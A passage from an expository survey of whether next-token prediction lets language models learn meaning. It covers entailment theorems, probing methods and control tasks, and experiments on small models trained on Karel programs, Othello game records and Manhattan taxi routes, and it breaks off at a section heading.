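Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, prove that these frequencies can reveal entailment. They begin with a "uniformly truthful" speaker, who has a situation, or world, in mind and repeatedly picks at random from the sentences that are true in it. One option is an end mark, $, which counts as true in every world and finishes the text. A reader sees only the texts and isn't told which world the speaker had in mind. Let p(xy) be the probability that a text begins with sentence x followed by sentence y, averaged over all the worlds. Then x entails y exactly when p(xy) = p(xx).

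Suppose John has 0, 1, 2 or 3 cats, with equal probability. Let x be "John has at least two cats", y "John has at least one cat" and z "John has no cats".

| John's cats | What the speaker can choose | Probability of each choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | z, $ | 1/2 |
| 1 | y, $ | 1/2 |
| 2 | x, y, $ | 1/3 |
| 3 | x, y, $ | 1/3 |

A text can begin with x and then y only if John has two or three cats. In each of those worlds the probability is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, so

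p(xy) = 1/4 × 1/9 + 1/4 × 1/9 = 1/18.

The calculation for p(xx) is the same, so p(xy) = p(xx) and x entails y. In the other direction, p(yx) is also 1/18, but a speaker can say y twice when John has only one cat:

p(yy) = 1/4 × 1/4 + 1/4 × 1/9 + 1/4 × 1/9 = 17/144.

This is about twice as large, so y does not entail x.

The difference between 17/144 and 1/18 is 1/16, which is the contribution of the one-cat world, where y is true and x is false. The general proof works the same way. Every world in which x is true and y is false adds a positive amount to p(xx) − p(xy), and no other world adds anything, so the difference is zero only if no such world exists, which is what it means for x to entail y.

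If every speaker wrote "dogs" instead of "cats", all the probabilities would stay the same. The theorem therefore shows how to recover inferences between sentences but not what the words refer to, so Bender and Koller could accept it.

### Speakers who avoid repeating themselves

People do not choose true sentences at random, and they seldom say the same thing twice. Merrill and colleagues therefore consider "Gricean" speakers, named after Paul Grice, who try to be informative and brief. The probability that such a speaker produces a text is proportional to exp(αI − c). Here I is the increase in the logarithm of the probability that a listener gives to the speaker's world, c is the cost of the text, such as its length, and α sets how much the speaker cares about informing the listener. For these speakers, x entails y exactly when

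p(xy)/p(x$) = p(yy)/p(y$).

The right-hand side compares the probability of repeating y with the probability of stopping. A second y gives the listener no new information, so this ratio depends only on how much effort it takes to say y. If x entails y, y is equally redundant after x, and the left-hand ratio should be the same. For example, if speakers are a thousand times less likely to repeat "John has at least one cat" than to stop, they should also be a thousand times less likely to add it than to stop after "John has at least two cats".

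As written, the proof requires that y give the listener no new information after x in any world where y is true. That makes sense if the listener could already infer y, but ordinary listeners also learn from true sentences that they could not infer. With such a listener, the equation can hold without entailment. Suppose rain and dry weather are equally likely, and someone has just said "It is Tuesday". If it is raining, adding "It is raining" doubles the probability the listener gives to the right world. With α = 1, the speaker is then twice as likely to say it as a redundant sentence that takes the same effort. If it is dry, the speaker never says it. On average, the speaker is exactly as likely to say "It is raining" as the redundant sentence (assuming that "It is dry" takes the same effort), although Tuesday does not entail rain. The test fails here only by coincidence, because any other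 α would break the tie.

Merrill and colleagues also prove a more general theorem, which covers any kind of speaker and any relation between meanings. Some test based on text probabilities detects the relation if and only if, whenever two interpretations of a language disagree about which sentences stand in that relation, at least one text has a different probability under the two interpretations. This condition is very weak, since what sentences mean surely affects how often people write them. But the proof does not identify the test, and it may be that no computer program could carry it out.

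### How much text the test needs

Merrill and colleagues calculate that estimating these probabilities by counting sentences would take about 10¹⁰ sentences of text to test entailment between four-word sentences, roughly the amount used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. For ten-word sentences it would take about 10¹⁷, or ten million times as much, because each additional word makes a sentence about 21 times rarer in their calculation. The test would also be rather imprecise, since they allow the estimated ratios to be wrong by a factor of up to 2.7.

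These estimates appear too low. The test needs the frequencies of pairs of sentences, so the paper's appendix starts with a cost twice that of a single sentence, but its final formula omits the factor of two. Restoring it gives about 2 × 10¹⁶ sentences for four-word sentences and more than 10³² for ten-word ones. For comparison, Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens would make fewer than 10¹² sentences of 20 tokens each.

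A language model can assign a probability to a sentence it has never seen, so it might need much less text than a method that counts whole texts. Merrill and colleagues tested this on an artificial language with three worlds and seven possible utterances, using up to 10 million texts from a simulated Gricean speaker. A trigram model, which predicts each utterance from the previous two, distinguished entailed pairs from other pairs better than counting did, and it handled long texts better.

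Ordinary language is harder because the test depends on p(yy), and training barely penalizes a model for misestimating the probability of a pointless repetition. If some repetition makes up one text in a billion, giving it a tenth of its true probability raises the model's average loss by less than three billionths of a nat per text. Researchers have since tried the test on real language models.

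### When the words leave something out

Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, prove a different negative result, about what a speaker intends on a particular occasion. They divide a reader's uncertainty about the intended meaning into two parts:

H(meaning | utterance) = H(meaning | utterance, context) + I(meaning; context | utterance).

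H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows the context, and the second is the uncertainty that the context would remove. If there are N possible meanings, the probability a of recovering the right one from the utterance alone satisfies

a ≤ 1 − (H(meaning | utterance) − h(a)) / log(N − 1),

where h(a) is the entropy of an event with probability a.

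Mandarin speakers, for instance, often drop pronouns. Suppose that, given the words of a sentence, the missing pronoun is equally likely to be "I", "you", "she" or "they", so the uncertainty is 2 bits. For a = 1/4, h(a) is 0.81 and log₂ 3 is 1.58, so the right-hand side is also 1/4, and no system can do better than guessing, however much text it has trained on.

Cheng and Cotterell checked the limit on about 900,000 short lines from Chinese television subtitles, a fifth of which had a dropped pronoun. They calculated that the highest possible accuracy was about 93 per cent. A simple rule, to choose the pronoun in the line if there was one and "I" otherwise, was right 85 per cent of the time. Classifiers trained on the hidden states of six models, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, did little better.

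In this proof, however, "context" includes the earlier conversation, and the models saw each line by itself. A language model normally reads the preceding lines too, which would often identify the missing person. A fluent Mandarin speaker who read one isolated subtitle would face the same limit. The theorem therefore describes a limit on the information in a message, and a model that reaches it may still have learned the language. The same limit applies when a user's request leaves out something that only the user knows.

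### Why the theorems do not contradict each other

No finite set of queries can determine whether two expressions are always equal in the hidden-number example, but four probabilities are enough to determine whether one sentence entails another when the speakers are Gricean. These results are compatible because the four probabilities have to be exact. Each is an average over all worlds, of which there may be infinitely many, so one exact probability can summarise infinitely many cases, while a learner who tries one n at a time never gets such a summary.

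Nobody with only a finite amount of text gets one either. Suppose x and y differ in only one world, where x is true and y is false, and that world has a probability of one in a billion. Then p(xx) and p(xy) differ by at most a billionth, and they would look equal in a modest sample. A larger sample might reveal the difference, but, as with the hidden number, there could always be a rarer exception.

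Cheng and Cotterell's limit is compatible with the entailment theorem because a reader can know that "She has chewing gum" entails "Someone has chewing gum" without knowing who "she" is.

None of these theorems describes real training, since Merrill and colleagues assumed a perfect oracle in 2021 and a perfect model in 2022. The negative result also sets a standard that users rarely need. A model that was right about leq() for every n up to a trillion would still fail to emulate the language, but hardly any programmer would notice the failure.

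### What an ideal predictor has to track

The theorems so far treat the model as a black box that supplies probabilities, but others concern what must be inside it. In the cat example, a text that begins "John has at least one cat" rules out the world with no cats. By Bayes' rule, the probability that John has one cat is then 3/7, and the probabilities of two and three cats are 2/7 each. An ideal predictor has to use this information to give "John has at least two cats" its correct probability of 4/21 as the next sentence. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) describes prediction the same way, with an optimal observer that keeps a probability for each hidden state of the process that generates the data and updates these probabilities after every token.

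But the predictor does not need separate probabilities for two and three cats. The same sentences are true in both worlds, so only the combined probability of the two worlds, 4/7, affects the text. To predict text perfectly, a model needs to track only those differences between situations that change what people write.

It is less clear where in the model this information has to be. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state as a summary of the text so far that is sufficient for predicting all the text that follows. According to *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), earlier work showed that transformers with minimal next-token loss must represent the probabilities of all future text. But *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that the hidden state from which a model computes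 its next token need not be a belief state.

The two claims fit together if the information can be spread over several hidden states. Suppose a story begins with a key in a red box, and the next word will be "the" whatever the box's colour. The latest hidden state can omit the colour, because a transformer can still use the earlier words when the colour matters. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that a summary used for next-token prediction may drop any information about the past that does not change the next token's probabilities. If a probe fails to find the colour in one hidden state, the model may still have access to it elsewhere.

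### How prediction arranges words and contexts

Besides its hidden states, a model has an embedding, a fixed list of numbers, for each token. In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) studied how training arranges these lists. Their analysis uses a table with a row for every word and a column for every context, containing a 1 if the word follows that context in the training text and a 0 if not. They subtract each column's average, then apply singular value decomposition, which breaks the table into simple patterns ranked by strength. In a small example with contexts such as "The organism that grows roots is", the strongest pattern separated plants from animals, and the next separated mammals from other animals.

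Zhao and Thrampoulidis argue that next-token training moves the embeddings towards these patterns, starting with the strongest, although the model never constructs the table. A small transformer distinguished animals from plants by its 20th pass through the data. It distinguished finer categories, such as things that live in water, between the 40th and 200th passes.

The theory assumes that training can choose each context's embedding freely, without the constraints of a transformer, and that it continues indefinitely. It also requires embeddings to have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words, but real vocabularies usually have many times more words than embeddings have dimensions. The proof about the order of learning replaces the cross-entropy loss with squared error. "Semantics" here also includes grammar. On simplified children's stories, for example, the groups that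 emerged included past-tense verbs, prepositions and names.

Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, proves a version of the distributional hypothesis that covers both next-token and masked-token prediction. Let D be the squared distance between the embeddings of two tokens. Let H be the Hellinger distance between the sets of contexts in which they occur, which is 0 if they occur in the same contexts equally often and 1 if they share none. Then

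√(1 − e^(−bD)) − √(ε/f) ≤ H ≤ √(1 − e^(−BD)) + √(ε/f),

where ε is the gap between the model's loss and the lowest possible loss, f is the frequency of the rarer token, and b and B are positive constants that depend on the model. If prediction is perfect, ε is zero, and two tokens with exactly the same contexts get the same embedding. Harris's "oculist" and "eye-doctor" would come close. The proof assumes unlimited data, the usual output layer and enough variety among the contexts to keep b above zero.

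The guarantee tells us nothing about rare words unless the loss is very close to its minimum. Suppose the loss is 0.01 nats above the minimum. For two tokens that each make up a twentieth of the text, the error term √(ε/f) is about 0.45. For a token that occurs once in 10,000 tokens, it is 10, and since H is never more than 1, the inequality then allows any arrangement. Reducing the error term to 0.1 for such a token would require a loss within a millionth of a nat of the minimum. Real embeddings of rare words may still be good, but this theorem does not explain why.

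Wang also proves that pretraining can make post-training easier by narrowing the choice of tokens. If pretraining reduces a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens to 50 plausible continuations, part of the bound on how much reward post-training misses depends on ln 50, or 3.9, instead of ln 50,000, or 10.8. However, the proof assumes that a token writers would never use is no better than one they would use. This excludes the worst kind of objective mismatch, in which writers commonly use a wrong continuation and never use the useful one.

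*I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of analysis from words to concepts. In the paper's theory, hidden concepts such as topic or sentiment generate the text, and the context affects the next token only through them. If the text almost completely reveals the concepts, and some technical conditions hold, the model's final hidden state is approximately a linear function of the logarithms of the concepts' probabilities given the context. This could explain why simple probes often work. But a sceptic about learning meaning from text would dispute the assumption that the text reveals the concepts, which the theorem does not justify.

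### Almost perfect prediction

A loss close to the lowest possible one may reveal little about a model's hidden states. It was already known that if two models give exactly the same probabilities, and their hidden states and embeddings are varied enough, then the final hidden states of one are a linear transformation of the other's. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that this fails when the probabilities are only nearly the same. However small the allowed difference, some pairs of models within it have final hidden states that are not even roughly linear transformations of each other.

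The proof uses extremely confident models. Suppose two models both give "beer" a probability of 0.999999 in some context. One might place "beer" near "wine" and the other near "gravel". This changes which unlikely words come second but has almost no effect on the loss.

The theorem does not show that training produces such odd models, but Nielsen and colleagues found considerable differences between the hidden states of image classifiers that performed about equally well. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks were more alike, so larger models may have an inductive bias towards similar solutions.

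Training for longer does not always reveal more semantic structure. Long contexts rarely occur twice, so most of their columns in Zhao and Thrampoulidis's table would contain a single 1. If two such contexts have different next words, their columns do not overlap, however similar their meanings. For balanced data of this kind, an existing theory predicts that a model trained to the end will place all contexts with different next words equally far apart.

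Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, tested this with small transformers. In one experiment, 800 inputs described coloured shapes, such as a small dark red circle, and each had one correct label out of eight, such as "red circle". Early in training, the hidden states for red circles were more similar to those for red squares than to those for blue squares. After thousands more passes through the same data, this pattern weakened, and in the larger models the distances between labels became closer to equal. These models were approaching a perfect fit to a fixed set of examples, whereas the ideal model in the entailment theorem matches the probabilities of the language as a whole, including texts that no training set contains. The same loss can therefore have one optimum for a fixed training set and another for the whole language, and a model trained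 on finite text might have more semantic structure before it fits that text perfectly than after.

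## Small models trained on artificial languages, programs and games

Researchers have to measure what a real model learns from finite text, which is hard with ordinary English because nobody has a full account of what English sentences mean or knows everything a large model has read. With an artificial language, researchers write the rules, so a computer can work out the correct meaning of every string. They also choose what the training text leaves out. If the text never mentions where a robot was halfway through a program, but the robot's position can still be recovered from the model's hidden states, the model can't have copied it from the text.

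### How a probe works, and whether it does the work itself

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model keeps track of where Anna's key is. They write a few thousand short stories in which the key ends up in the attic or the cellar, run the model on each story, and save the hidden state at the last token with the label "attic" or "cellar". Without changing the model, they then train a probe to predict the labels from the hidden states for most of the stories, and test the probe on the rest. The simplest probe, a linear one, multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results, and predicts "attic" if the total is above a threshold. A non-linear probe is a small neural network, which can also use more complicated combinations of the numbers.

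A probe may score highly even if the model hasn't worked out the location itself. The hidden state might contain only a record of the story's words, and the probe might have learned from thousands of labelled examples to work out the location from those words. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a powerful enough probe can learn any task from a hidden state that preserves the whole input.

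Hewitt and Liang propose checking a probe with a control task that the probe can solve only by memorising. Their main example uses the hidden states of ELMo, a 2018 language model, to predict parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "cat" might count as an adverb wherever it occurred. ELMo could not have learned these labels from English. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real parts of speech and 71.2 per cent on the random ones, while a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8. The difference between the two scores, which they call selectivity, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the non-linear one, so the non-linear probe's high score is weaker evidence about what ELMo had learned.

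Control tasks also have problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that they remove the ambiguity of real language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb, and that the ideal solution to a control task is pure memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), control scores dropped substantially when the hidden states came from an untrained model, so the scores depend on the hidden states as well as on the probe. Belinkov's review of probing, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), notes that it is unclear how to apply control tasks to properties of whole sentences.

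Even if the information is in the hidden state, the model might not use it. Belinkov describes an experiment in which a probe recovered a property that was useless for the model's task because it had been the same in every training example. To test whether a model uses the information, researchers change the hidden state so that the probe gives a different answer, let the model finish its computation, and check whether its prediction changes to match. The results have been mixed. In one study that Belinkov reviews, adjusting hidden states with a probe for singular and plural improved a model's performance on sentences testing verb agreement. In another, researchers removed properties that probes had detected easily, and the model's predictions did not necessarily get much worse.

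### A language of true and false

Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, built a language from T (true), F (false), "and", "or", "not" and brackets. Each expression has the same value wherever it occurs, so an ideal learner given enough assertions can provably work out which expressions are equal. The training text consisted of 819 million equations between expressions with the same value, such as "(T and F) = (F or F)". Neither side of an equation was ever just T or F, so the text never gave an expression's value directly.

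Wu and colleagues trained two models of about 87 million parameters, one with next-token prediction and one with masked-token prediction. They tested whether a probe could predict from a model's hidden states whether two unseen sentences had the same value. They also tested the models more directly, without a probe, by having them complete equations, for example by choosing T or F for the gap in "(T or F) = (T and __)". Guessing would be right half the time in both tests.

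They also trained models on a version of the language with the same grammar, but where the meanings of T and F depend on the rest of the sentence. "(not T)" makes every T in the part of the sentence beside it count as false, and "(not F)" makes every F there count as true. For example, "((not T) or (T or F))" is true in the original language because of its last T, but false in the new one.

| Accuracy (%) | Next-token, fixed meanings | Next-token, shifting meanings | Masked, fixed meanings | Masked, shifting meanings |
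|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple probe | 98.8 | 79.9 | 50.1 | 49.5 |
| Probe that weighs up all the tokens | 100.0 | 82.5 | 63.8 | 49.7 |
| Direct test | 97.0 | 91.1 | 95.4 | 50.4 |

Next-token training clearly taught the fixed meanings but did less well with shifting ones, and the averages don't show how uneven the failures were. The direct test used five phrasings of the gap. An average of 91.1 with the reported standard deviation of 19.9 is possible only if four phrasings gave almost perfect scores and one gave about 55 per cent. One of the five training runs behind the 82.5 also failed, ending near 50 per cent, so the other four must have averaged about 90.

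The masked model shows how misleading a failed probe can be. With fixed meanings, the simple probe did no better than chance, but the model filled the gap correctly 95.4 per cent of the time, so it could evaluate the sentences. It may have evaluated them only when there was a gap to fill, whereas the probe received hidden states for each sentence by itself.

*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) describes a similar mismatch in a model trained on programs that assign values to variables. The model performed well, but the best linear probe recovered only 31 per cent of the variables' values and 9 per cent of complete program states. The researchers found the information by patching, in which they replaced one component's output at one token with its output for a different program and measured how the answer changed. The model passed along pieces of information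 as the computation required them, and a probe that looks for the whole program state in one place would miss them.

The success of next-token training also depended on whether the text included equations with the same sentence on both sides. When Wu and colleagues left these equations out, the simple probe scored 50.5 per cent, compared with 92.7 per cent when they were included. It reached 98.8 per cent only when every equation also appeared in reverse. An equation such as "a = a" holds whatever a means, so these equations add no information about which sentences are true. They seem to have helped training find a solution that the other equations already allowed. A theorem about what text contains would not predict this effect. It is also unclear what could play the same role in English, where people rarely write statements like "a dog is a dog".

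### A robot on a grid

Bender and Koller thought that a model could learn from unit tests only if a developer equipped it to interpret them. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, tested whether next-token training would be enough. Their programs control Karel, a robot from a teaching language, on an eight-by-eight grid with obstacles and markers. Karel can move forward, turn left, turn right, pick up a marker or put one down. Jin and Rinard removed loops and conditions from the language, so each program is a list of these instructions.

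They generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten instructions. For each program they made five random grids, ran the program on each grid, and wrote out the starting and final grids as text, followed by the program. The text showed where the robot started and finished but never where it was in between. They then trained a model with 350 million parameters, starting from random weights, to predict the next token of this text over about 2.5 billion tokens.

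In the test, the model had to write a program for each of 10,000 new sets of five before-and-after grids. A program counted as correct if it produced all five final grids, even if it differed from the one Jin and Rinard had used to make them. By the end of training, 92.4 per cent of the model's programs were correct.

Training went through three phases. For the first half, the model babbled, writing highly repetitive programs (at one point it answered every request with nine "pick up marker" instructions), and about 10 per cent were correct. Over the next quarter, which Jin and Rinard call syntax acquisition, its programs became much more varied, but accuracy rose only to 25 per cent. In the final quarter, semantics acquisition, the variety stayed about the same while accuracy climbed to over 90 per cent. Perplexity on the original programs kept improving at its previous rate during this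 last phase, so perplexity alone would not have shown that the model had learned to write working programs. The programs also became shorter, on average, than those in the training text, which you would not expect from imitation alone.

To look for the missing steps, Jin and Rinard executed each program as the model wrote it. After every instruction they recorded which way the robot faced, where it was relative to its starting point, and whether an obstacle was in front of it. They then trained probes to predict these three things from the model's hidden states. The geometric mean of the three accuracies was 63.2 per cent for a linear probe, 79.1 for a probe with one hidden layer and 82.3 for a probe with two. In the second half of training, these scores and the share of correct programs rose closely together. This is only suggestive, because two things that both improve with training will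 be correlated even if neither depends on the other.

The training text never included the result of a program with fewer than six instructions, so the model could not have recalled these states. The strongest probe still got the robot's position right 93 per cent of the time after one instruction and 75 per cent of the time after five.

Jin and Rinard also argue that the hidden states contain information about steps the model has not yet written, but the evidence for this is weak. The strongest probe predicted the robot's state two steps ahead with 77.3 per cent accuracy. Someone who knew the current state and guessed that it would not change would score 75.6 per cent. One step ahead, the same guess would score 83.9 per cent, higher than the probe's 79.2.

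### Changing what the instructions mean

The more complex probes scored higher, as they would if they computed part of the answer themselves. The hidden states might contain only the starting grids and a list of the instructions so far, and a strong probe could learn to execute those instructions. An ordinary control task would not test for this, because its random labels remove the step-by-step structure that such a probe would use.

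Jin and Rinard therefore kept the same programs and hidden states but changed what the instructions meant. They swapped left and right in one version and reassigned all five instructions in another, so that "turn right" moved the robot forward, "move" turned it left, and so on. They then executed every program again under the new meanings and trained new probes to predict the resulting states. If the hidden states contained only a list of instructions, the new probes should do about as well as the originals, since a probe could learn either set of meanings. If the hidden states already encoded the robot's state under the original meanings, the original probes should do better.

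| Accuracy (%) | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | All five reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

All the new probes did worse. The gap for swapped directions was close to zero in the babbling phase and grew as the model learned to write correct programs. This would be surprising if the probes alone explained the results.

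But the gaps do not measure exactly how much the model contributed. The strongest probe reached 76.1 per cent on meanings that the model had never encountered, so the probe itself could account for much of the 82.3 per cent. Reassigning all five instructions also raises the number of turn instructions from two to four, which probably makes the robot's direction harder for any probe to track. Swapping left and right avoids this problem, since the new task is a mirror image of the old one. However, a probe can often get the swapped position by reflecting the real one, so we should expect a small gap even if the model represents the real position.

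The final grids also complicate the result, because the model had read them and they give clues to the robot's real states but not to the altered ones. When Jin and Rinard replaced them with empty grids, the gap for swapped directions never exceeded 0.7 points, while the gap for reassigned instructions stayed between about 4 and 15. The model had never seen such input in training, so its hidden states may have been less orderly than usual. The experiment supports the view that the model represented something about the robot's state, but it does not show how much. Jin and Rinard also did not edit the hidden states to see whether the model would write a different program.

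A model can learn much more exactly when the text does show every step. *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (2026) describes a transformer trained on step-by-step records of randomly generated programs in a language called MicroPy. The transformer then executed unfamiliar programs written by people, with every token correct. Next-token training can therefore teach a model to run programs. Bender and Koller's Java example was meant to show that a model trained only on code could not learn this, but the MicroPy model had seen programs being run. The Karel model had to infer what happened between the first grid and the last.

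### A board that the text never shows

In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A record of the game lists only the squares played, such as C5 or D6. To know the current colour of the disc on C5, a reader has to follow every capture since someone played there.

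In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million such records of random legal games. They gave it no rules and no description of the board, such as which squares are adjacent. After training, the move to which it assigned the highest probability was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. To rule out memorisation, they trained another model without any of the games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves. On games this second model had never seen, its most probable move was illegal 0.02 per cent of the time.

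A non-linear probe classified each square as black, white or empty from the hidden states, with an error rate as low as 1.7 per cent. The same kind of probe had an error rate of about 26 per cent on an untrained network. So the probe probably did not compute the captures itself, although the error rate might also have been higher on the untrained network because that network preserved the list of moves in a less usable form.

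Li and colleagues then edited the model's internal representation of the board. They adjusted the hidden state in small steps until the probe's output changed the colour of one chosen disc, then had the model predict the next move. They had to repeat the edit in several successive layers, because the model otherwise restored the original disc using information from earlier layers. They compared the legal moves on the edited board with the same number of the model's most probable moves, and counted the wrong inclusions and omissions. Across 1,000 positions, the model averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit.

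They also tried 1,000 edits that produced boards no legal game could reach. The model averaged 0.06 errors on these, against 2.59 without the edit. It could not have memorised the legal moves for boards that never occur, so it must have worked them out from the edited board. This is much stronger evidence than the Karel probes provide, and it meets Williams's demand that a system's behaviour depend on its internal map.

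### "Mine" and "yours"

Linear probes had error rates above 20 per cent in this first study, and Li and colleagues concluded that the model did not store the board in a simple linear form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the probes had failed because of how the discs were labelled. They labelled each disc as belonging to the current player or the opponent, rather than as black or white. With these labels, a linear probe classified about 99.6 per cent of squares correctly in the best layer, compared with 75 per cent for black and white.

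This makes sense in hindsight, because the rules are the same for both players, so a model that tracks "mine" and "yours" needs only one procedure for finding legal moves. A linear probe cannot recover the colours from this, because "mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, and a weighted sum cannot reverse its answer depending on whose turn it is. If Nanda and colleagues had not thought to probe for "mine" and "yours", people might still believe that the model stored the board in a complicated way.

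The new encoding also made editing easier. To change a square, they replaced the hidden state h in each layer with

h + αv,

where v is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at that square, and α sets the strength of the edit. Changing a disc's owner in this way led to 0.10 errors on average, slightly fewer than the older method, and erasing a disc led to 0.02.

The model's representation of the board did not explain everything it did, though. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the first one where their probes could recover the whole board. Towards the end, most empty squares tend to be legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough to predict them. Editing the board representation still worked in this part of the game, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edits, which suggests that the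 model used both the board representation and shortcuts.

A model whose top choice is almost always legal can still give some probability to illegal moves. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability an Othello model gave to illegal moves grew over the course of the game and reached 7.1 per cent at move 58.

Other researchers have repeated the main finding with different models and games. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and matched their internal features to the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy without supervision. According to *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025), Adam Karvonen found in 2024 that chess models represent both the board and estimates of the players' skill, neither of which is included in a list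 of moves.

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained single models on two games at once. In one experiment, the games were Othello and a copy with the names of the squares scrambled, so the rules were identical but the game records looked unrelated. The directions that probes found for the two boards had an average similarity of only 0.03, on a scale where 1 means identical. Rotating one set of directions to fit the other raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions rotated in the same way. In other experiments, the two games had different rules, and the researchers could edit a model's representation of one game's board with a probe trained on the other game almost as well as with the game's own probe. The models had learned a common way to represent boards that did not depend on the particular tokens.

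### From game records to ordinary text

The Othello model is enough to refute the claim that next-token training never produces a representation of what the text is about, as long as meaning includes the state of the situation behind the text. The model does not have meaning in Bender and Koller's sense, because nobody who generated the random games intended to communicate anything. It also cannot connect C5 to a place on a physical board, since the game records would be the same if the board were a mirror image of the usual one.

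These experiments were also unusually favourable to the model. In a random Othello game, the board and the player to move determine which moves are legal, and every legal move is equally likely, so tracking the board helps a model predict almost every token. In a novel, the location of a key might affect one word in ten thousand. The artificial texts also contained no lies, jokes or mistakes. The Othello model was trained on 20 million games on the same board, and the Karel model was trained on half a million programs, each repeated about six times.

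Li and colleagues trained a second model on championship games, in which people chose their moves to win. This is the closest any of these studies comes to ordinary text. The model's top choice was illegal 5.17 per cent of the time, and the best non-linear probe had an error rate of 9.4 per cent, compared with 1.7 per cent for the first model. The second model was trained on less than a hundredth as many games, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to human play and how much to the shortage of data. Cao and colleagues summarise later tests in which a championship model could make different predictions for the same board, depending on the moves that led to it.

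## Accurate predictors that lack the rules behind their data

A test that only counts legal moves gives an Othello model a perfect score even if the model makes two different predictions for the same board, as long as both are legal. Two studies led by Keyon Vafa of Harvard developed stricter tests, and other researchers have since disputed how to interpret models' failures on them.

### Why legal moves reveal so little

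*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a simplified Connect-4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A move is legal if the chosen column has room left. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks a column at random, without keeping any record of the game, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

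Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has recovered the rules of such a world if, after every possible history, it gives some probability to each legal token and none to any illegal one. But a model can come very close to this standard and still be far from having the rules. Suppose a column has room for 1,000 discs and holds 500 in one position and 501 in another, with everything else the same. The shortest sequence of moves that is legal in only one of the positions drops 500 more discs into that column, so a model that confuses the two makes no mistake before the end of that sequence.

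Vafa and colleagues therefore test longer continuations, in worlds with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. In their compression test, they take two histories that lead to the same state, generate continuations after one, and check whether the model also accepts them after the other. A model accepts a continuation if it gives each of its tokens a probability above 1 per cent. In their distinction test, they take two histories that lead to different states and look for continuations that are possible after only one. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model accepts after the right history and rejects after the other. Of all the continuations that the model accepts after one history and rejects after the other, precision is the share that are in fact possible after only the first.

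### Routes through Manhattan

They applied these tests to transformers trained on taxi rides across a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. Each training text gave the starting point, the destination and then the turns, such as "N" or "SW". One model learned from shortest routes, another from routes that would be shortest if traffic changed the effective lengths of the streets, and a third from random walks. For journeys not in its training data, the first model found the true shortest route 97 per cent of the time.

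| Share, from 0 to 1 | Shortest routes | Shortest with traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top prediction is a legal turn | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction, precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction, recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes without detours | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
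| Valid routes, 1% of turns replaced | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Valid routes, 10% replaced | 0.08 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, 75% replaced | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |

The detour tests sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with a random legal one. Replacing one turn in ten ruined almost every route from the first two models.

Some of the low scores for these two models may reflect good prediction. A driver on the shortest route never turns away from the destination, so a model of such drivers should give those turns almost no probability, even where the street exists. The tests count this as an error because they compare the model with the street map, not with the drivers. But the detours show why the difference matters to someone who wants directions, since the training data contained nothing about how to recover from a wrong turn.

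Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-walks model. They had it generate routes for 6,400 pairs of places and added a nonexistent street only when a route could not otherwise be drawn. The resulting map had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. A map drawn from correct routes, with random errors inserted at the model's error rate, was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the model's errors were not just occasional departures from a correct map.

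### A good map that the model sometimes misuses

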